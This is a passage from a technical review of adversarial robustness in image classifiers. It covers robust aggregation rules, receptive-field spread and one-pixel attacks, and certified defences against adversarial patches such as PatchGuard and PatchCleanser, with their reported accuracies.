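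An earlier design called GroupSort sorts values only in pairs, and Zhang and colleagues proved that it needs a great many layers to represent general Boolean functions. Results on MNIST digits fit the theory. At an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.3, a shallow GroupSort network had a certified accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 93.40% for SortNet.

On CIFAR-10, SortNet's lead depends on the size of the perturbation. The table compares SortNet with STAPS and SABR, two methods of training ordinary ReLU networks for certification, using figures from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

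| Method | ℓ∞ limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 2/255 | 67.7% | 56.9% |
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.3% |

The ReLU networks have no global guarantee, so each image is certified separately, by calculating a range that each value in the network must stay within. At 2/255 this works better than SortNet, although it can be slow. COLT, an older method of this general kind, certified 60.5% at 2/255 but took more than a day to check the test images, whereas SortNet took eight seconds. At 8/255 SortNet is five points ahead of SABR. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) has since reported further gains for ReLU networks. Its method is to train each network to match the outputs of an adversarially trained one on perturbed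 images, while keeping the calculated ranges narrow.

Other recent networks have higher certified accuracies, but for much smaller perturbations. BRONet, whose layers are weighted sums that preserve ℓ2 length, certifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images within an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Its accuracy was 21.0% under an attack that could change each value by up to 8/255, which allows perturbations twelve times as long as that radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends ℓ2 certificates to networks with billions of parameters and improves on most of BRONet's results, at similarly small radii.

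SortNet's certificate is nearly exact, but its accuracy is low. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is 40.39% and PGD reduced its accuracy to 41.50%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. It classified only 54.84% of clean images correctly, compared with more than 90% for an ordinary ResNet. SortNet is also not a convolutional network. Its CIFAR-10 version consists of fully connected layers, in which every unit takes all the previous layer's values as input, and its designers left a convolutional version to future work.

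### A median in place of the sum

Hou, Torkamani and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*, changed the aggregation rule inside ordinary networks, including convolutional ones. They started from the fact that a weighted sum solves a least-squares problem. For D inputs with weights a₁, …, a_D, the sum is the value of z that minimises

(z/D − a₁x₁)² + … + (z/D − a_Dx_D)².

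Squaring gives distant values a lot of influence. If we replace the squares with absolute values, the best z is D times the median of the products. This is called the least-absolute-deviation solution.

The exact median is awkward to train with, so Hou and colleagues approach it by repeated reweighting. They begin with the ordinary sum, z. Each product then gets a weight equal to one over its distance from the current average:

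w_d = 1 / |a_dx_d − z/D|.

The new estimate is D times the weighted average of the products:

z_new = D × (w₁a₁x₁ + … + w_Da_Dx_D) / (w₁ + … + w_D).

In the example with nine values, changing one value to 1,000 raises the mean to 114.7. The first reweighting lowers the estimate to 19.3 and the second lowers it to 6.0, while the true median is 4. Each layer then outputs a blend of the plain sum and the reweighted sum.

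This design can run on already trained weights, which isolates the effect of the aggregation rule. In a three-layer fully connected network for MNIST, a blend of 70% sum and 30% reweighted sum raised accuracy under the gradient-sign attack from 31.8% to 73.7% at ε = 0.05, while lowering clean accuracy by about one point. At ε = 0.3 the network still misclassified more than 90% of the digits. Hou and colleagues also found that the change helped less against ℓ∞ attacks than against attacks that limit the ℓ2 norm or the number of altered pixels, as one would expect from the breakdown point.

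The method didn't carry over to a deep convolutional network. In a narrow 18-layer ResNet, a blend with only 10% of the new rule cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.89% to 59.23% and slightly reduced accuracy under PGD at 8/255. With 60% of the new rule, the network did no better than chance. Fine-tuning all the weights raised clean accuracy to 71.79% and PGD accuracy to 50.89%, but by then both the structure and the learned features had changed. The researchers also reported that perturbations grew less from layer to layer in a small convolutional network with the new rule.

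Their main comparison uses a ResNet with 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and six existing defences based on adversarial training:

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 80.90% | 44.35% | 42.14% |
| TRADES-2.0 | 82.80% | 48.32% | 36.40% |
| TRADES-0.2 | 85.74% | 32.63% | 19.00% |
| MART | 79.03% | 48.90% | 43.88% |
| SAT | 63.28% | 43.57% | 39.72% |
| AWP | 81.20% | 51.60% | 46.90% |
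| Hou and colleagues | 80.43% | 57.23% | 64.60% |

The apparent large improvement in the last row is doubtful, because the new network's accuracy is seven points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. It should be lower, as it is for all six older defences, because AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD. The higher accuracy means that AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples that plain PGD found.

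The same reversal appears at 8/255 and 16/255 in three narrower ResNets with the new rule, but in none of the corresponding ordinary networks. The reweighted layers seem to obstruct AutoAttack, perhaps because the weight 1/|a_dx_d − z/D| changes sharply when a product is close to the current average, which could make the gradient a poor guide. The evaluation is therefore incomplete, and 57.23% is only an upper bound. An adaptive attack could compute the gradients with plain sums in place of the reweighted ones, then test the resulting images on the real network.

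### CrossMax and its re-evaluation

An attack of just that kind undid another defence with an unusual aggregation rule. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that an image altered to fool the last layer of a network often still looks like its true class to the middle layers. They attached a small classifier to each of many layers in a 152-layer ResNet and combined the classifiers' votes. A plain average would let one badly fooled classifier outvote the rest, so they devised a rule called *CrossMax*:

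1. For each classifier, subtract its highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any classifier now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median of the remaining scores, or the third-highest when the classifiers differ in quality.

The network also received each image at four resolutions at once, with random noise and shifts. Without adversarial training, an ensemble of three such networks reached about 72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These results were close to or better than those of the best adversarially trained models.

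A median did little by itself in one of their comparisons, which combined ten separately trained ResNets and attacked the whole group. At 8/255, accuracy fell to about 0% whether they took the mean or the median of the scores. A median protects against a minority of fooled networks, but this attacker could alter the image to fool most of the ten at once. Only the two subtractions together made a difference, raising accuracy at 4/255 from 4% to 22%.

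Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that most of the apparent robustness was gradient masking. They trained a single network with the published code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as they improved the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
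| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, with CrossMax replaced by a mean while computing the attack | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

Taking the better of two such attacks for each image left 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The largest drop came from removing CrossMax during the attack and then testing the images on the full defence. If CrossMax had made the network robust, images that fooled the averaging network should have failed to fool the full defence. Fort found a bug in the first version of this re-evaluation that allowed perturbations beyond the limit, and the figures here come from the corrected version. They don't cover the larger ensembles or the adversarially trained versions, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those models.

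### Learned aggregation rules

A network can also learn its aggregation rule, and *Beyond Weighted Summation* describes two kinds of unit that do this. One weights each product by its size raised to a learned power p, so the unit behaves like a maximum when p is large and like a plain average when p is near 0. The other gives more weight to products that are close to many others, roughly as a median does. The network also learns the proportions in which to blend each unit with an ordinary sum.

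During training on CIFAR-10, p fell from 1 to between 0.43 and 0.50, so the networks came to give large values less emphasis. The effect on accuracy was small. With random Gaussian noise added to the test images, a standard convolutional network scored 77.73%, the version with learned powers 78.41% and the version with all three rules 77.52%. The paper highlights robustness scores of 0.991 for a fully connected network with the new units and 0.890 for a convolutional network without them, but the ordinary fully connected network already scored 0.984.

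The experiment on convolutional networks also provides little evidence about convolution, because the new units replaced only part of the classifier at the end and left every convolutional layer unchanged. The study tested only random noise, not adversarial perturbations.

### Average, maximum and second-largest pooling

Pooling layers are the only part of an ordinary convolutional network that already combines values in different ways. If a dense perturbation changes every pooled value by at most ε, neither the average nor the maximum can change by more than ε, so the two are equally safe. They differ when the changes are random or affect only a few values. Averaging n values divides a change to one of them by n, whereas the maximum rises by the full amount of any increase in the largest value.

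Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, analysed the random case for the final pooling layer, which reduces each channel's grid to a single number. Suppose that the changes at the N grid positions are independent, average out to zero and lie in a range of width R. The probability that the pooled average moves by γ or more is then at most

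2 exp(−2Nγ² / R²).

Enlarging the grid from 4×4 to 8×8 quadruples N, which halves the γ for a given probability. But for maximum pooling, their bound on the movement grows by about 18%, because more positions mean more chances of a large change. They conclude that networks should have larger grids before average pooling, and report that adversarially trained networks gained both clean and robust accuracy when they enlarged the grids.

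The proof doesn't explain that gain, because an attacker's changes are neither independent nor zero on average. If an attacker raises all N positions by the same amount, the average rises by that amount, whatever N is. Enlarging the grids also changes the computation in the layers before the pooling, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the pooling rule.

A more direct test keeps the grid as it is and replaces the maximum with the second-largest value, a rule known as *drop-max*. *MIRST-DM* (2022) describes this change to the first pooling layer of a 50-layer ResNet that classifies breast ultrasound images. It reports the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. For a network that already had robust training, the score improved by 3.38% under the gradient-sign attack, 36.66% under PGD and 58.51% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small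 perturbation that causes a misclassification. It also improved by 2.89% on clean images. These gains are large for such a small change, but the dataset was small, and the results don't include an adaptive attack that might reveal gradient masking.

In *Why drop-max is effective in making convolutional neural networks (CNNs) more robust*, Xian, Kosheleva and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation. They showed that taking the second-largest value is the only rule whose output always stays between the original third-largest and largest values when any one input is replaced. In the example with nine values, changing a 4 to 1,000 moves the second-largest value from 5 to 6, the original maximum. If an attacker can replace k inputs, the corresponding rule is to take the (k + 1)-th largest value.

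This argument applies when a few inputs change by any amount, but the attacks in the ultrasound experiment were dense. When every input can move by ε, the second-largest value can move by ε, just like the maximum, so the theorem can't explain the measured gains. It also doesn't guarantee protection against a one-pixel attack. In a standard 50-layer ResNet, the first pooling layer comes after a convolution with 7×7 kernels and a stride of 2. Changing a single pixel that isn't near the border can therefore alter between 9 and 16 neighbouring values in each channel, enough to fill a 3×3 pooling window.

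## How a local change spreads as receptive fields grow

A changed pixel alters the first-layer units whose kernels cover it. Each of those units feeds several units in the second layer, and so on through the network. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, call the units that receive a given unit's output its projective field. Following these connections from a pixel to a later layer gives the pixel's *affected region*, the units in that layer whose receptive fields contain the pixel. Receptive fields and affected regions describe the same connections from opposite ends, so we can calculate one from the other.

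### How far one pixel can reach

The width of a receptive field depends only on the kernel width k and the stride s of each layer. The standard calculation, which *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) works through for a game-playing network, keeps track of two numbers. One is r, the width of the field in pixels. The other is j, the distance in pixels between the fields of neighbouring units. Both start at 1, and layer l updates them as follows:

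rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + (kₗ − 1) × jₗ₋₁

jₗ = jₗ₋₁ × sₗ

A kernel of width k covers k − 1 units beyond the first, and each unit's receptive field starts j pixels further along the image than the previous one's. The layer therefore widens the receptive field by (k − 1)j pixels. Padding around the border doesn't affect this increase.

With five 3×3 layers of stride 1, j stays at 1 and each layer adds 2 to the receptive field's width, so the final field is 11×11. A pixel at least five pixels from the border of a CIFAR-10 image can affect 11 × 11 = 121 positions in the fifth layer, in every channel. If the second and fourth layers have a stride of 2 instead, j doubles twice and the later layers widen the field faster. The table compares the two networks for a pixel near the middle of the image.

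| Layer | Field, all strides 1 | Positions reached | Field, two strides of 2 | Positions reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3 | 9 of 1,024 | 3×3 | 9 of 1,024 |
| 2 | 5×5 | 25 of 1,024 | 5×5 | 4 to 9 of 256 |
| 3 | 7×7 | 49 of 1,024 | 9×9 | 16 to 25 of 256 |
| 4 | 9×9 | 81 of 1,024 | 13×13 | 9 to 16 of 64 |
| 5 | 11×11 | 121 of 1,024 | 21×21 | 25 to 36 of 64 |

Downsampling shrinks the grid, so the pixel reaches fewer positions but a much larger share of the grid. In the fifth layer, the pixel reaches 12% of the grid without downsampling and between 39% and 56% with it, depending on how the pixel lines up with the strides.

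Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solved the recurrence to get a single formula:

r = 1 + the sum over all layers of (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁.

They also extended the calculation to networks with skip connections, where the path with the widest field determines the network's receptive field as long as the paths are aligned. They calculated a final receptive field 195 pixels wide for AlexNet, 483 for a 50-layer ResNet and 1,507 for a 152-layer ResNet. These networks usually take images about 224 pixels wide, so in the two ResNets a pixel near the middle can affect every position in the last grid.

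### Why reach overstates influence

A pixel in the centre of a receptive field can influence the unit through many paths, and a pixel in the corner through only one. In the five-layer network without downsampling, a path takes one of three horizontal steps in each layer: left, straight on or right. The numbers of horizontal paths from the 11 columns of the field to the unit are

1, 5, 15, 30, 45, 51, 45, 30, 15, 5, 1.

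The vertical steps follow the same pattern, so the central pixel has 51 × 51 = 2,601 paths and each corner pixel has one. The central 5×5 pixels make up about a fifth of the field but account for 68% of the paths. The 40 pixels around the edge account for less than 2%.

Suppose each layer has a single channel, no ReLU and nine equal weights of 1/9. If one pixel changes by 1, the unit directly above it in the fifth layer changes by 2,601/9⁵, or about 0.044, and the units at the corners of the affected region change by about 0.00002. All 121 changes add up to exactly 1, the size of the original change. If the network then averages the whole grid, the average moves by 1/1,024, the same amount as if the network had averaged the original pixels. In this example, spread alone does not strengthen the effect on the output.

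Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned this path counting into a general theory. They measured a pixel's influence on a unit by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel, and defined the *effective receptive field* as the region where this influence is not negligible. For a deep stack of identical stride-1 layers with non-negative weights, they showed that the influence approaches a bell curve centred on the middle of the field. With n layers and equal weights, its standard deviation in each direction is

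√(n(k² − 1)/12).

With equally weighted 3×3 kernels, the standard deviation of a unit's effective receptive field is 1.8 pixels after five layers and 3.7 after 20. The full receptive field widens from 11 to 41 pixels. Quadrupling the depth therefore nearly quadruples the width of the region that can influence a unit, but only doubles the spread of the pixels that influence it appreciably.

When the weights are random with a mean of zero, contributions from different paths partly cancel. The bell curve then describes the variance of a pixel's influence, so the typical size of that influence is proportional to the square root of the number of paths. In the five-layer example, the central pixel would typically have 51 times as much influence as a corner pixel, rather than 2,601 times.

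Training also changes the effective field. Luo, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet without downsampling on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32 pixels. The network's full receptive field was 74×74 pixels. Its effective field grew considerably during training but still didn't fill the image. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, the full field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150. Kernel sizes and strides therefore limit how far a pixel's influence can spread, and the learned weights determine how much of that range it noticeably affects.

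The difference between the full and effective fields is even bigger in larger trained networks. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, fitted bell curves to the effective fields of ResNets trained on ImageNet. Between the 50-layer and 152-layer versions, the full field grew from 427 to 1,451 pixels, but the standard deviation of the effective field stayed at about 60, although the square-root rule predicts growth. (The full fields differ from those of Araujo and colleagues because the implementations differ.) The effective field was still large compared with the image, since a circle with a radius of two standard deviations is 240 pixels across. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports that, for a 101-layer ResNet on photographs enlarged to 1,024×1,024 pixels, more than 99% of the measured influence lay within 23.4% of the image area.

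Downsampling enlarges the effective receptive field as well as the full one. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured effective fields in a 50-layer ResNet on 5,000 photographs and found that they grew from one stage to the next by a factor roughly equal to the stride. Halving the grid thus roughly doubles the width of the area that appreciably influences each unit.

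A local change can reach a wide region through many paths and still have no lasting effect. In untrained networks, the scale of the random weights determines whether a small difference between two inputs dies away or grows with depth. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) describes this transition and reports one of the same kind in convolutional networks. Two networks with identical receptive fields can therefore respond very differently to the same changed pixel.

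### The one-pixel attack

The one-pixel attack is a direct test of whether a highly local change can alter the output. The version that Su and colleagues devised needs only the network's class probabilities, not its gradients. It uses *differential evolution*, a search method that repeatedly recombines and selects candidate solutions:

1. Generate 400 candidates, each consisting of five numbers: a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values.
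2. Create 400 new candidates, each by combining the numbers of three randomly chosen existing ones.
3. Compare each new candidate with one of the old ones and keep whichever does more to mislead the network.
4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, or until the attack reaches a set level of success.

The change to the single pixel is usually large. In the researchers' main experiments, successful attacks moved each of its colour values by an average of 123 to 158 steps on the 256-level scale, depending on the network. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. The researchers also attacked AlexNet on 150 ImageNet photographs, each with 51,529 pixels, and succeeded on 16.04% of them, although the network's average confidence in the wrong answer was only 22.91%.

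Most other evidence comes from small images, in which each pixel carries more of the information. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 32 studies and criticised the field for relying too much on simple benchmarks. Success rates on CIFAR-10 are therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable networks are at higher resolutions.

### Propagation maps

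In their layer-by-layer comparison of a ResNet before and after a one-pixel change, Vargas and Su summarised the differences in each layer as a *propagation map*. At position (a, b) in layer i, its value is

PMᵢ(a, b) = maxₖ |Fᵢ,ₖ(a, b) − F′ᵢ,ₖ(a, b)|,

where Fᵢ,ₖ is channel k of the layer for the original image and F′ᵢ,ₖ is the same channel for the altered one. If three channels change by 0.1, −0.8 and 0.3 at some position, the map's value there is 0.8. A second version takes the average of the absolute differences, which in this case is 0.4.

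In the successful attack described earlier, the difference widened with depth, as expected from the receptive-field calculation, but the evidence that it also became stronger is mixed. In the maximum map, its strength rose in some layers and fell slightly in others, while in the average map it stayed about the same throughout. The average map also showed that the difference was concentrated in a few channels.

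The researchers then moved the changed pixel to positions where the attack failed. In one case the difference had almost vanished by the last layer, which fits the idea that an attack fails when its effect doesn't spread. Two other cases contradict that idea. In one, the difference was at least as strong as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence in the right answer fell from 99% to 52%, not quite enough to change the answer. In the other, the failed attack mentioned earlier, confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

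In 1,000 trials, 318 attacks succeeded and 682 failed. The average map of the successful attacks was strongest near the centre of the image, and the affected area expanded in deeper layers. Vargas and Su reported in an earlier version of the paper that the average map of the failures was much the same, except that the changed pixels tended to be further from the centre and the differences were more evenly distributed. The average size of the difference in each layer didn't separate successes from failures either.

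This weakens the claim that spread causes the misclassification, because if it did, the successful trials should show more spread than the failed ones. The comparison is limited, though, because both sets of trials came from the same search, which favours pixels that lower the network's confidence. Many of the failures were therefore probably near misses rather than harmless changes. The case in which confidence fell by only one percentage point is stronger evidence, since the difference was widespread but barely affected the answer.

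A propagation map shows where a perturbation spread and how large it was, but not whether it favoured the wrong class, because the map discards the sign of each difference and the channel in which it occurs. If a channel's average rises by 0.5, the "cat" score rises by 1 when its weight for that channel is 2 and falls by 1 when the weight is −2. The map is the same in both cases. Large differences can also cancel across channels, or raise the scores of two classes equally and leave the margin between them unchanged.

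### Moving the change to a neighbouring pixel

In a second experiment, Vargas and Su tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked a ResNet and LeNet, an early and much smaller convolutional network, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each successful attack, they applied the same change once to a random pixel and once to one of the eight pixels next to the original, without searching again for a better colour.

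| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in 5,000 images | 2,934 (59%) | 1,638 (33%) |
| Of these, still successful at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Of these, still successful at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

A neighbouring pixel was about seven times as likely to work as a random one for LeNet and ten times as likely for the ResNet. These figures apply only to images that the original attack had fooled, so they don't mean that an arbitrary change near the middle of an arbitrary image works a third of the time.

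Vargas and Su concluded that the vulnerability lies in receptive fields rather than in individual pixels or units. Neighbouring pixels share most of their connections. In the five-layer network without downsampling, the affected regions of two adjacent pixels share 110 of their 121 positions. Another study, *Visualizing One Pixel Attack Using Adversarial Maps* (2020), also found that successful attack positions cluster, mostly in areas where the output is especially sensitive to the pixels.

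Shared receptive fields can't fully explain the large gap in vulnerability between random and neighbouring pixels. In a network with only stride-1 convolutions and a final average, moving the changed pixel would move the whole pattern of differences with it. Away from the border, the average would stay the same, so a distant pixel would be as vulnerable as a neighbouring one. The gap probably also depends on the image content around the pixel, which determines which ReLU units are active. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same part of the same object, so they share that content as well as their receptive fields.

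Architecture can also make neighbouring pixels differ in influence. When a 3×3 kernel moves two positions at a time, some pixels fall under one placement of the kernel, others under two and others under four. Kim and colleagues found that this produced a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels in the trained networks they examined. The pattern disappeared when they replaced the odd-sized kernels in strided layers with even-sized ones. They suggested that a one-pixel attack could exploit the strong pixels, but they didn't test this. The checkerboard might be one reason why two-thirds of the attacks failed after moving by a single pixel.

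### What spread explains about local and dense changes

As receptive fields grow with depth, a tiny change can alter units that respond to large parts of an image. A first-layer unit takes input from only the few pixels around the change, but a later unit may combine it with evidence from the whole object. If receptive fields stayed small, the change could still reach the class scores through the final average, but it could alter only the features of its immediate surroundings. Wide receptive fields therefore give a local attacker more features to interfere with, which is why some defences against patches keep the fields small. Whether the interference changes the predicted class depends on the learned weights, the rest of the image and the margin between the class scores.

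A dense perturbation gains much less from spread, because it already changes pixels in the receptive fields of all 1,024 first-layer positions of a CIFAR-10 image. A wider field does, however, give each deep unit more changed values to combine. In the five-layer examples, a unit's field contains 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 input values without downsampling and 21 × 21 × 3 = 1,323 with it.

Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared few-pixel attacks with a dense attack, PGD, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. They mapped how sensitive the class scores were to each pixel before and after an attack. Changing a few pixels by a large amount tended to shift the sensitive area towards or away from those pixels, but had little effect on the last convolutional layer's map for the correct class. PGD left the sensitive area in roughly the same place but made it more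 diffuse, and it strongly disturbed the map for the correct class. Based on only a handful of example images, the comparison suggests that a local change mainly introduces misleading evidence at one place, while a dense change disrupts the evidence already there.

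## Small receptive fields as a defence against patches

If wide receptive fields give a patch many features to interfere with, narrowing the fields should limit the damage. *PatchGuard* builds a provable defence on this idea. The paper begins by measuring what a patch does inside an ordinary 50-layer ResNet.

The network averages its last grid of features and then computes the class scores. Both steps are linear, so computing scores at each position first and then averaging them would give the same result. Each position therefore has its own *local prediction*, the class with the highest score there.

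For each image, the researchers optimised a patch covering 3% of the pixels at each of five random locations and kept the most damaging result. They used ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean images | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions, with patch | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
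| Increase, in percentage points | 24.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Wrong final predictions, with patch | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

The paper attributes the vulnerability to two properties of the network. The first is its 483×483 receptive field, which is so large that even a small patch falls within the receptive fields of most positions. The second is linear averaging, which let the patch skew the average by producing extremely large scores for the wrong class at some positions.

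The ImageNette results suggest that both properties matter. With the patch in place, 43.6% of local predictions were still correct, yet the final prediction was almost always wrong. A simple count of local predictions would probably have given the correct class for some of those images.

### Counting the features a patch can corrupt

The researchers got small receptive fields by using *BagNets*, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had designed to make a network's decisions easier to interpret. A BagNet is a 50-layer ResNet with 1×1 kernels in place of many of the 3×3 ones. A 1×1 kernel doesn't widen the receptive field, so the final fields are only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. In effect, the network classifies many small, overlapping crops and averages the results.

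The number of features that a patch can corrupt depends on its width p, the width r of the receptive fields and the distance s between neighbouring fields. Along one dimension, feature number i depends on pixels i·s to i·s + r − 1. A patch that starts at pixel a covers pixels a to a + p − 1. The two ranges overlap only if

a − r + 1 ≤ i·s ≤ a + p − 1.

This interval contains p + r − 1 whole numbers, and only every s-th whole number is a multiple of s. The patch can therefore corrupt at most

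⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up.

BagNet-17 has r = 17 and s = 8, and produces a 26×26 grid of features for an image 224 pixels wide. A 32×32 patch, which covers 2% of the image, can corrupt up to (32 + 16) / 8 = 6 features in each direction, or 36 of the 676 features (about 5%). With BagNet-33, the limit rises to 8 in each direction, or 64 features. For the ordinary ResNet, where s is 32, the limit is 17 in each direction, but the final grid is only 7×7, so the formula allows a patch to corrupt all 49 features.

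### From corrupted features to a certificate

Small receptive fields don't guarantee robustness by themselves, because a single corrupted score can outweigh the other 675. *Clipped BagNet*, an earlier defence, prevents this by passing each local score u through the function tanh(0.05u − 1), which keeps it between −1 and 1. A patch that corrupts k features can then, at worst, contribute −k to the right class's total and +k to a rival's. The prediction is safe if the right class's total over the remaining features exceeds every rival's by more than 2k, which is 72 when k is 36.

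Clipping leaves the corrupted scores in the sum, whereas PatchGuard tries to delete them. Its method, *robust masking*, does the following for each class:

1. Replace negative local scores with zero.
2. Slide a window over the grid, as large as the largest region a patch can corrupt (here 6×6), and find the position where the scores for this class have the highest total.
3. Delete the scores in that window and add up the rest.

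The class with the highest remaining total is the prediction.

Suppose the attacker wants to turn "cat" into "dog". The unaffected features give "dog" a total of t, and the corrupted window adds e. The defence deletes the window with the highest total, which is at least e, so at most t remains, however large e is. For "cat", the attacker can at most reduce the corrupted window's total to zero. The defence then deletes a second window, which contains genuine evidence.

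If the evidence in the clean image totals 100 for "cat" and 40 for "dog", and no window contains more than 15 of the "cat" evidence, then "cat" keeps at least 100 − 15 − 15 = 70. "Dog" can't exceed 40, so no patch of this size can make "dog" win. The certification procedure repeats this comparison for every window position and every wrong class.

The proof also uses the fact that a patch corrupts neighbouring features. *De-randomised smoothing*, another earlier defence, classifies strips of the image and counts their votes. If a patch can corrupt k votes, this defence certifies an image only if the winner leads by more than 2k. PatchGuard gives the example of a row of eleven votes in which every third vote is wrong, leaving eight right and three wrong. If a patch can corrupt three votes, the lead of five is too small for de-randomised smoothing to certify the image. But any three neighbouring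 votes include a wrong one, so the patch can flip only two right votes, and the right class still wins by six to five.

### The cost in accuracy

The table compares both BagNet defences with an undefended ResNet. The patch covers 2% of the image in ImageNette and ImageNet, and 2.4% in CIFAR-10.

| | ResNet, clean | Clipped BagNet, clean | Clipped BagNet, certified | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, certified |
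|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 99.6% | 94.9% | 60.9% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 49.5% | 7.1% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 84.2% | 9.3% | 83.9% | 47.3% |

Most of PatchGuard's drop in clean accuracy comes from the network rather than the masking. An undefended BagNet-17 classifies only 56.5% of ImageNet images correctly, and robust masking lowers this by about two points. Part of the network's drop in accuracy was due to the training procedure. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a newer procedure and got 67.3% from BagNet-17 and 80.1% from the ResNet, which narrowed the gap between the two networks from 20 points to 13.

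Training also affects certified accuracy. PatchGuard trained its BagNets for a further 20 epochs while masking the region with the most evidence for the right class, which imitates the worst case in the proof. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 13.3% to 26.0%, with the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy.

The effect of field size is clearest for large patches. With an 8×8 patch on CIFAR-10, the same robust masking gave these results:

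| Receptive field | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 33×33 | 87.9% | 20.6% |
| 17×17 | 83.3% | 26.8% |
| 9×9 | 75.0% | 37.5% |

The researchers enlarged the images to 192×192 pixels, so each field covers less of the original photograph than its width suggests. On ImageNette with a 2% patch, the narrowest fields gave the lowest certified accuracy, 82.8%, compared with 86.7% for the 17-pixel fields. Narrow fields make the network misclassify more images even without a patch, and a certificate can't help with those.

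### Masking the image instead

A network can also be certified without small receptive fields. One early method calculates the range that each value in an ordinary network can take when a patch is present. It certified 30.8% of CIFAR-10 images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, but clean accuracy was only 47.8% and training required too much computation for large networks.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, took a more practical approach and hid the patch before the image reaches the classifier. They use a set of masks such that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, 36 masks are enough: six positions in each direction, with masks 64 pixels wide and at most 33 pixels between their starting points. The defence then works in two rounds:

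1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If they all get the same label, return it.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority and add every mask to it in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

One round would not be enough to recover the right label. The attacker may control the result for every copy in which part of the patch is still visible, and could use some of these copies to create false minority labels.

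The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that takes at most 666 classifications. Suppose the image shows a cat and meets this condition. One first-round mask hides the patch, so the classifier labels that copy "cat" and still does so under every second mask. A wrong label can't be unanimous in either round, because one mask in each round hides the patch and restores the label "cat". The third step can't return a wrong label either, because "cat" would then be a minority label and would already have passed the second step.

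This argument applies to any classifier that tolerates two masks, whatever the size of its receptive fields. The classifier can be a ResNet or a *vision transformer* (ViT), a network without ordinary convolutional layers in which every part of the image can influence every feature from the first layer onwards. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a ViT reached 83.9% clean accuracy and certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, more than twice PatchGuard's figure.

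*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels by treating each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and applying PatchCleanser to each. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it achieved an average precision of 85.3% on clean images and a certified average precision of 44.9%.

### CertMask and its voting rule

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report still higher certified accuracy with only one round of masking. They place the masks so that several, six in the main experiments, cover each possible patch. If the masked copies disagree and some label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, they report 75.5% certified accuracy for a ViT and 69.8% for a ResNet.

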